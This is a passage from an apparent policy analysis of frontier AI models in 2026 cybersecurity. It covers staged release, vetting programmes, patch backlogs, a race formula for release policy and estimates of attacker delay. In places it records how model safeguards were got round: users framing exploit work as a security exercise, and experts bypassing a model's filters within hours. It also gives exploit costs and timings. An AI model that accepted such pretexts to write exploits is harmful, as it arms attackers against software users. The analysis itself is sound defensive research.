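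The exemption for open models matters less for the newest abilities, because open models are months behind closed ones. A 30-day review of a closed model can still delay attackers who would otherwise use it on the day of release. The exemption matters more once an open model catches up on a particular task, because anyone can then download a model that can do it, with no review, no vetted first group of users and no filter that the developer can enforce.

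The administration has also considered requiring American companies that host Chinese open models to accept liability for breaches, and placing restrictions on Chinese developers that would cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These measures might make American businesses safer or slow their adoption of the models, but they would do little to delay criminals, who can download the weights from a copy in another country.

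On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate White House accord. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is also voluntary, and none of the Chinese developers whose open models lead the field signed it. It may help the American companies keep to similar standards, but attackers can still download the same alternatives.

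### Anthropic's two decisions in November

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and had separately delayed training its next one. Some headlines treated the two decisions as one.

The release pause directly concerns misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has given no end date. It applies to new models, so the public can still use those already on sale. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay.

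The pause delays attackers only on tasks that the unreleased models can do and no available model can. For those tasks, the delay lasts until Anthropic ends the pause or a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei describes the leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, the pause alone probably cannot hold back a skilled attacker for much longer than a few months, though the delay could last longer if the rival that catches up also restricts its model.

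The training delay is different because it affects a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It plans to use the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continue.

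If Anthropic holds off on a training run for six weeks, other developers keep training their own models in the meantime. An attacker may therefore be able to get similar abilities from another developer before the six weeks are over.

The security work may do more to slow determined attackers than the later start. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Making model weights harder to steal also protects the other safeguards, which would not apply to a stolen copy.

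Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company alone knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. But Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved the date, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the claim that investors always punish caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and postponing a training run did not take any current product off sale.

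### Erosion and convergence together

In 2026, restrictions on each ability eroded as it became less unusual, while developers converged on vetting access to newer and stronger models. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks after announcing the first one, and Z.ai published weights that could do some of the same exploit work less than three months after Fable 5's release. Attackers can now get abilities that were exceptional in April from several sources, but they still have to get past OpenAI's checks to use GPT-6 Cyber's abilities.

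By November, the three leading American developers all had vetting programmes. Google had promoted a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code, but its Fairwind Program now also gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. Shao (2026) reports this in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* and describes the three companies as competing for security customers. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double, from $25.9 billion last year to $51.3 billion this year.

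That market helps explain why vetting spread. A developer that sells its least restricted model to banks and security firms but refuses it to the public loses less revenue than it would under a complete ban. But each company also has a commercial reason to approve more customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for a select group on November 5, it planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

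The order of events does not prove that the companies copied one another. OpenAI began vetting users before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and each may have been responding to its own test results. How far competition caused the erosion is also unclear. Anthropic may have released Fable 5 in June because rivals were catching up, because its filters had improved, or because defenders wanted access. GLM-5.3 is a clearer case of competition shortening the delay, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model's weights.

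## Do defenders use the time?

Delaying attackers protects people only if software makers use the time to fix flaws and users install the fixes. Finding a flaw without fixing it leaves it as open to attack as before. In 2026, defenders with early access to strong models found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them, so the value of a delay now depends mostly on how quickly maintainers fix known flaws and users install the fixes.

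### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

Someone first has to find the flaw, confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a patch, and each user has to install it. The times below come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) and Microsoft's Autopatch schedule.

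| Stage | Recent times | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 12 hours for 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel | Very little, given a strong model |
| Confirming | 30 hours for AI agents to trigger 1,724 of them | Experts have to check the agents' results |
| Reporting | Finders often keep a flaw private for 90 days | Maintainers have limited time to read reports |
| Writing a patch | About two weeks for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview | Maintainers have to write or review it |
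| Releasing | Monthly at Microsoft, quarterly at Oracle | Fixed schedules |
| Installing | Up to 11 days with Autopatch, a year or more on some machines | Testing, restarts and neglect |

AI has sped up the search for bugs most. The security company Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. The model built a testing setup in a day that would have taken a skilled researcher weeks, according to the company's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). It also found several flaws.

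Confirming flaws is faster too, but people still have to check the results. In an early run of OpenAI's kernel project, agents reported 200 exploits that gave full control of the machine. Human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. Without that check, maintainers might have repaired the wrong code and left the exploit working.

The two-week figure for patches is probably too optimistic. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious open-source flaws and maintainers had fixed 75, so an average based on finished patches would leave out the slow ones. Mosk reports that the large companies that later joined Project Glasswing fixed only 28% of flaws within 90 days of hearing about them through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings.

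### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Companies that own the affected code can start fixing it immediately. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that business customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning and repair product, patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

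Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a ledger of the flaws it reports. The table's May data come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) and The Indian Express, its September data from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and its November data from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

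| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Listed in the ledger | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | Not given | 75 (serious flaws only) |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The 217 fixes recorded by November were only 0.6% of everything found, but this understates the maintainers' work because they had not yet been told about most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the November ledger listed 1,654 entries as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn, 193 as waiting to go to maintainers, 4,866 as sent to them and 217 as fixed. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the valid flaws they knew about.

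Four weeks later, Anthropic's count had risen to 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The number of flaws is almost the same as the number maintainers knew about on November 2, so Anthropic may have been catching up on fixes it had not recorded. It had earlier gone from May until about the start of September without updating the ledger.

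Verifying possible flaws is a bottleneck, as is patching them. By October 8, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, and maintainers who request one of its free scans have to check the findings themselves. This reduces Anthropic's backlog but shifts the checking to maintainers, who often have less time for it.

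The quality of the reports varies. By May, Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be as serious as rated. But in November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described a minor one. Curl has had many audits, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most projects.

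VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knows of attacks on only two. Its researcher Patrick Garrity treats the low number as a sign that the findings fall short of Anthropic's claims. But the number alone isn't enough to show that, because attacks would also be rare if the programme were succeeding. Its purpose is to fix flaws that attackers have not found.

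### The Linux kernel run

OpenAI's work on Linux shows how much one well-funded team can now find. In mid-October, its researchers ran GPT-6 Cyber on the latest kernel. AI agents first picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Other agents then searched that code for flaws, triggered them on isolated machines and wrote exploits. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw.

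The run produced exploits for 948 flaws, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. It cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw, less than half the cost per flaw of a similar run three months earlier. In that July run, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

Ten days after the run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main kernel code. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299. Patching about 6% of the flaws in ten days is fast for volunteers and company engineers facing hundreds of reports at once, but each patch still has to reach every Linux distribution and then every server or phone.

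According to International Business Times Australia, 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, and OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Other people had presumably already found the remaining 360. If so, separate searches are finding many of the same flaws, and an attacker with a good enough model could find some of them too. This makes it risky to leave a reported flaw unfixed on the assumption that only the finder knows about it.

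Linux maintainers may be catching up. On November 8, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true" (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*).

Defenders have also beaten rival exploit writers in at least one case. Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working exploits. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that the patch broke exploits the teams had already prepared.

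### Thirteen firms with early access

Mosk's study is the best attempt so far to measure what early access changed. It compares Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners, plus IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese technology firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join later. For each firm, Mosk counted the flaws made public each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

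The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. If disclosures tripled at the Glasswing firms and rose by half at the Chinese firms, it would attribute a doubling to early access. Mosk estimates

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is a firm's number of disclosed flaws in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for some companies always disclosing more than others, and the month effect for changes that affect everyone.

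The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures were about 120% higher than they would have been without access (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, at about 150%, so the firms were not just reporting trivial bugs.

Anthropic chose these firms, which weakens the comparison. They are among the world's largest software companies, and their disclosures might have risen anyway because they have money, security staff and other AI tools. Mosk found no significant difference in trends before March 2026, and no effect in a test that treated the programme as if it had started a year earlier. These checks help, but they can't rule out another change that affected large American firms that spring. The Chinese firms also lacked other American models, so part of the 120% may come from access to those models.

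Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China that were not launch partners. Measured against this group, the increase was only about 40%. The 26 firms had access to GPT-5.5 and other public models, so this comparison is closer to measuring what Mythos Preview added. But it stops in May, because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. The estimate is also imprecise, with the usual 95% interval running from a slight decrease to just over a doubling.

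The 120% and 40% figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was only about 27% above its February level in the first month of access and 68% above it in the second, and it grew further after that. The 40% estimate covers only those early months.

Mythos Preview may not have caused the whole increase. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, but they made up only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. The firms probably found some of the flaws with no named finder themselves, but other AI tools may also have contributed a good deal to the increase.

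Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% in fixing flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. But these results cover only flaws the firms eventually fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks, so a large backlog could exist without appearing in these figures.

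### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers apparently never use most published flaws. Mosk tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026, and found public evidence of attacks on 1.4% to 2.4% of them, depending on the type of firm. The attacks that did happen often came early.

| Maker of the software | Flaws attacked | Already under attack when published | Median days from publication to first evidence |
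|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 221 | 57% | 0 |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | 75 | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 63 | 25% | 175 |
| All others | 1,265 | 41% | 17 |

The dates show when someone publicly reported an attack, so the attacks may have started earlier. For more than half of the attacked flaws in Glasswing firms' products, attackers did not need to wait for a disclosure. Slowing the writing of n-day exploits would not have helped with those flaws, because a defender would have had to find them first.

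After early access began, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. However, Mosk found no significant change in the number of attacked flaws when comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. The share can fall without any drop in that number if firms disclose more flaws. For example, if attackers use 5 of 300 disclosed flaws before early access and 5 of 600 after, the share halves.

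The defenders were therefore mostly removing flaws that nobody was exploiting yet. Some of these might have become zero-days in 2027, but six months is too short to know. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the number of attacked flaws is too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Industry-wide figures are less encouraging. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and ITPro reports that the number of exploited flaws followed a similar trend. Google's count includes many software makers with far fewer resources than the 13 firms in Mosk's study.

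Once a patch exists, any further delay depends on how quickly users install it. Mosk's data do not show when anyone installed a patch. Most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of installing updates within two weeks. The work of patching has since grown. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,413 flaws, more than the company had fixed in all of 2025, according to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* (2026). Microsoft has begun to group similar flaws so that administrators can decide which patches to install first.

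### What a patch gives away

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so fixing more flaws also gives them more n-days to use against anyone who does not update. Xiao and colleagues found that with safeguards switched off, even Anthropic's public models could turn patches into exploits, though less often than Mythos Preview.

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and attackers would have found 20 of them in the coming year. Defenders find and patch all 1,000. A company that updates every week no longer has to worry about the 20. A company that never updates is in more danger than before, because it still has all 1,000 flaws and attackers can now work out from the patches where each one is.

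Mosk's results do not yet show this harm. Researchers and others published about two thirds more exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws than before, roughly in proportion to the number of flaws disclosed, but attacks did not rise to match. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. That may change as open-weight models make exploits easier to write. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a Firefox user who simply visited it.

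Based on its kernel work, OpenAI says defenders should assume that a well-resourced attacker with even a low-privilege account on a machine without the latest patches can take full control of that machine. The company recommends extra barriers, such as sandboxes, to limit the damage.

### October 2026

So many serious flaws and attacks became public in October 2026 that some security experts called the month "Black October". The most important case involved PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a remote attacker take control of a web server. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

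Sundararajan's *Black October* names two groups that used AI to find the flaws. The company Calif used OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source maintainers. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used in-house models. Both groups told the PHP Foundation, which announced on October 20 that an emergency update was coming. The fixes came out the next day.

Defenders with early access to strong models used their head start to find a dangerous flaw and have a patch ready within a day of the public warning. But details of the exploit leaked before the patch was out. The patch also did not cover older versions of PHP at first, so volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý had to help provide updates for them.

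Attackers reacted quickly. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. That figure shows how much attackers wanted to use the flaws but doesn't measure how often they succeeded. The US National Security Agency urged site owners to install the patch immediately or go offline until they could. Many sites went offline, including some government sites.

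Other events that month were less related to the head start. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that they differed greatly in type, scale and timing.

| Event | What happened | Bearing on the head start |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Researchers found two flaws, and attackers made millions of attempts | Defenders found the flaws first but lost part of their lead to a leak |
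| Microsoft's update | 1,413 fixes, many apparently for flaws found with Claude | Mostly favourable, though attackers were already using at least one flaw |
| GitLab | The company fixed a flaw of the highest severity | Favourable for users who updated promptly |
| LiteLLM | Someone hacked a version of this AI software, which went into quarantine within hours | Little, since early access to a model would not obviously have prevented it |
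| AOMEI Backupper | Researchers reported that attackers had tampered with its update servers from April to July | Unfavourable, since the attack went on for months |

Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, so the month included real AI-assisted attacks as well as a large number of disclosures.

Lambert, who writes about open models, says the strain on security teams looks like a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. Before October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from April, since the release of GLM-5.3 had caused little visible harm. Lambert still largely holds this view but is now nervous about it.

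GLM-5.3 is an imperfect comparison because its weights came out almost five months after Glasswing began, when Mozilla, Microsoft and others had already fixed many flaws. In April, attackers with the same model would have faced software that still had those flaws. Little harm in September is consistent with a head start that worked, but also with Lambert's view that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack.

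Several researchers using AI independently found a way to exploit the same long-standing flaw in PHP within a few months of one another. Attackers with comparable models could probably find such flaws just as quickly, so maintainers can't count on a year's head start to fix what a strong model finds.

### Defenders outside the programmes

In May, some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports so that they had time to write fixes. Anthropic now plans to move to a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter period gives attackers less time to find the same flaw while it is secret, but an overworked volunteer may not have a patch ready when the period ends.

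Programmes that provide staff may help these maintainers more than reports alone. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes security engineers reviewing findings before maintainers see them, then helping to write the patches. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research organisation to the work, across 19 projects. Anthropic supports a similar effort through the Open Source Security Foundation.

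Firms without early access may have benefited indirectly. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and found that, after the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The researchers apparently moved to software where they would not compete with Mythos Preview, though part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

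Early access did not directly help Chinese manufacturers, whose routers and cameras are common targets for botnets. Attacks on these products often come to light only months after a flaw is published, so a slow response to a disclosure is especially dangerous for the devices' owners. Those owners may be far from China and have no say in who gets access to American models.

Small institutions depend on others for patches and may not be able to install them quickly. International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* notes that organisations with outdated systems or few technical staff may struggle to respond in time. During the PHP emergency, a small council or clinic running an old version could wait for volunteers to write a fix, take its site offline or stay exposed.

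Industrial equipment may be even harder to protect. After an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI. Help Net Security reports that in a test by the industrial security company Dragos, a less restricted OpenAI model explored a mock power plant and found two zero-days in software for managing the relays that protect electrical equipment. Vetted access let Dragos find those flaws before an attacker did, but each plant that uses the software still needs a patch and a chance to install it.

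## How much delay does this add up to?

Whether a fix arrives in time depends on both the attackers' delay and the defenders' speed. Commey's race formula combines the two.

### The race between fixes and substitutes

In this race, selected defenders try to put a fix in place before attackers have an adequate substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. Their chance of doing so is

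μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the restriction in years. Attackers wait an average of 1/λ years, where λ is the sum of the rates of all their routes. Defenders take an average of 1/μ years to go from finding a flaw to installing the patch.

The first part of the formula, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the public release.

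Suppose the restriction lasts six months (τ = 0.5), attackers need 6.5 months on average to find a substitute (λ = 1.85), and defenders need four months on average to deploy a fix (μ = 3). The chance that the fix comes first is

3/4.85 × (1 − e^(−2.43)) ≈ 0.62 × 0.91 ≈ 56%

If defenders need 12 months instead of four (μ = 1), the chance falls to 27%. If they need four months but attackers have a second route that takes 12 months on average, λ rises to 2.85 and the chance is 49%.

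All these inputs are assumptions. The 6.5 months is the middle of Barry's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models, but that lag is not the same as an attacker's waiting time. The deployment times are round numbers. Commey lists both the attackers' real waiting time and the time from access to working protection among the quantities nobody has yet measured.

The formula also assumes that attackers who don't have a substitute are equally likely to get one on any day. With an average wait of 6.5 months, they would have a 14% chance of getting one in the first month and a 40% chance of still waiting after six. This assumption is reasonable for leaks and account thefts, which could happen at any time. It fits open-weight developers less well, because they need months to train a model and have recently trailed closed developers by a fairly steady four to seven months.

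If a substitute always arrives after exactly 6.5 months, attackers cannot win during a six-month restriction, so only the defenders' speed matters. The chance that defenders finish within the restriction is then 1 − e^(−μτ), which is 78% if they need four months on average and 39% if they need 12. The table also includes a case that combines the fixed date with a random leak, and one that uses the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

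| When attackers get a substitute | Fix comes first if defenders average 4 months | Fix comes first if defenders average 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At random, after 6.5 months on average | 56% | 27% |
| At random, with a second route averaging 12 months | 49% | 22% |
| After exactly 6.5 months | 78% | 39% |
| After exactly 6.5 months, or sooner through a random leak averaging 12 months | 65% | 32% |
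| After exactly 143 days | 69% | 32% |

Whether the wait is random or fixed changes the result by as much as 22 percentage points, even though the average wait is the same. Faster deployment helps defenders more than a longer restriction does. Cutting their average deployment time from 12 months to four roughly doubles their chance in every row, while making the restriction permanent would raise the first figure only from 56% to 62%.

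These figures apply to a single fix. A program may have many flaws, and an attacker needs only one that is still open. If a program has ten flaws, each with an independent 78% chance of being fixed in time, defenders have about an 8% chance of fixing all ten in time. The attacker would still have to find one of the remaining flaws.

### When restriction favours attackers

The formula covers only the defenders who receive the model early. Other defenders have to find a substitute, as attackers do, and may take longer. A state can steal a model or buy access through a middleman, but a small software company that obeys the law has fewer options.

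Commey compares the two groups by how long each can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less than earlier ones. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect

λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

discounted years of access. This rises with λ, so a restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access than excluded defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. The speed of the selected defenders, μ, plays no part in this result.

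In Commey's baseline, attackers wait a little over a year on average, and excluded defenders wait about 1.4 years. With ρ at 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and excluded defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the developer released the model immediately, so the restriction reduces access by 0.77 discounted years for attackers and 0.95 for excluded defenders.

This does not make immediate release the better policy. Marginal attackers have almost no other route to the capability, so a release would give them nearly all of its benefit at once. Attackers may also gain more than defenders from the same model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders. After a year, immediate release would still have added slightly more to the attackers' expected capability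 than to the defenders'.

Open-weight models probably narrow the difference in waiting times, because an honest company can download them as easily as a criminal can. Hugging Face did so in July when commercial models refused to analyse a break-in at the company. A defender without the hardware or staff to run such a model still has to wait.

### Which release policy does best?

Commey also compares four ways of releasing a model, scoring each by its benefits minus its harms. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the speed of attackers and defenders, the amount of casual misuse and the harm from being unable to recall published weights.

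| Policy | Share of settings where it scores best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many independent defenders who put the model to good use |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but large benefits from eventual wide access |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
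| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4%.

The scores also include benefits that have little to do with exploits, such as privacy, competition and local control. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of settings when Commey gives these benefits little weight, and in 6.5% when their weight is high. Commey's model covers dual-use AI in general, so the 43.6% is weak support for publishing the weights of an AI model that writes browser exploits. The settings with the most casual misuse are probably the most relevant to such an AI model, and the share of settings where controlled access is best rises to 38.2% among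 them.

Every input to the delay model is illustrative. The model also treats access as all or nothing, although real substitutes are often partial. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on some exploit tests, but in a two-hour test it completed 105 tasks while Mythos 5 completed 181, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. GLM-5.3 might therefore be an adequate substitute against one target and useless against another.

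Commey also assumes the attackers' routes are independent. If two routes depend on the same event, the second adds little, and the 49% in the worked example should be closer to 56%. The formula leaves out faulty patches and leaks from the selected defenders, and these omissions probably bias its results in defenders' favour.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners had the model during the two weeks Z.ai waited before publishing its weights, a short example of selected access followed by open release. Replacing the random 6.5-month wait in the first example with a two-week one would give a fix about a 10% chance of coming first if defenders averaged four months, and 4% if they averaged 12. The partners had access to evaluate the model, and two weeks was too short for much patching.

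### What an attacker can do with an open model

The estimates below measure delay against a scenario in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone, without filters, on April 7, 2026. They cover exploits for which that model was clearly better than its predecessors. For easier exploits, the delay was often close to zero, because Anthropic's older public models could already write some n-day exploits with their safeguards off.

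The most direct evidence on n-days comes from Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, it built a web page that stole a file from anyone who opened it.

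Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The testers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They described the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies hosting the model for them blocked it.

The testers tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. A criminal group could afford this, but most beginners could not. Someone who obtained a finished setup would pay only the $1,000.

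Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. The $20 Chrome exploit that GLM-5.3-Flash wrote in Anthropic's test started from flaws already public, which is easier than working from an unreleased fix. The most recent Firefox attacks relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27, so later versions may be harder to attack.

Finding zero-days is a different skill, and open models caught up earlier on some of its tasks. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the security company Semgrep describes testing how well models find a common website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best Claude model scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have delayed attackers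 much on flaws of this kind, because the Claude models tested were older, public ones.

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find a flaw in code and confirm it, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to CNA. Epoch AI suspects that leading models are close to the highest possible score on CyberGym, in which case the test cannot show which of them is better at finding difficult flaws.

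Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 helped Anthropic's researchers find new, exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and network device software, in addition to the browser flaws they chained into an exploit. Experts directed that work, so it is better evidence about organised groups than about beginners.

### Delay by attacker and task

The ranges in the table are inferences from the evidence beside them, and nobody has measured them directly. Medium confidence means several separate results support the range. Low confidence means the evidence is mostly indirect and the range could be wrong by many months.

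| Attacker | Task | Delay (inferred) | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal attackers | N-day | 5–12 months | GLM-5.3 arrived after almost five months, but is costly and difficult for a beginner to set up | Low |
| Marginal attackers | Zero-day | 9–18 months | The attacker also has to find a flaw, and strong models take up to a year to reach home computers | Low |
| Organised criminals | N-day | 1–7 months | Experts bypassed GPT-5.5 within hours; GLM-5.3 exploited Firefox but not the current Chrome | Medium |
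| Organised criminals | Zero-day | 5–10 months | GLM-5.3 found and exploited new browser flaws under expert direction | Low |
| States | N-day | 0–1 month | States employ exploit writers and can search for bypasses | Medium |
| States | Zero-day | 0–5 months | States have their own teams, and similar systems appeared by June | Low |

For marginal attackers, the lower end of the n-day range is the date when the first suitable open model, GLM-5.3, appeared. From then on, a beginner could rent access to it and describe the work as a security exercise. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks like this did not work on safeguarded Claude models, so before GLM-5.3 a beginner had no equally easy way to get a model's help with an exploit.

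The upper end is long enough for someone to package the work as a cheap tool, or for a similar model to run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less. That finding is about general ability, and small models may take longer to catch up at writing exploits. The largest open models still need far more hardware than a beginner is likely to have. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

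Some marginal attackers will give up for good, so their delay can't be given as a range of months. Others may be quicker than the table suggests, especially against small websites and add-ons, which are easier targets than browsers.

Organised criminals had a partial substitute within about three weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A group that could bypass its safeguards could use it to attack easier targets, so the n-day range starts at one month. For harder targets, most groups probably had to wait for GLM-5.3 at the end of August and then get it working. The range ends at seven months because the tests on Chrome were still failing in late October, so the delay for the hardest n-days may be longer.

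Criminals were already interested in open models by then. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a GuidePoint Security consultant described discussions on Russian-language forums about how easily GLM-5.2's safeguards could be bypassed for hacking. These discussions suggest that some criminals would try a stronger open model soon after its release, though they don't show that anyone wrote a new exploit.

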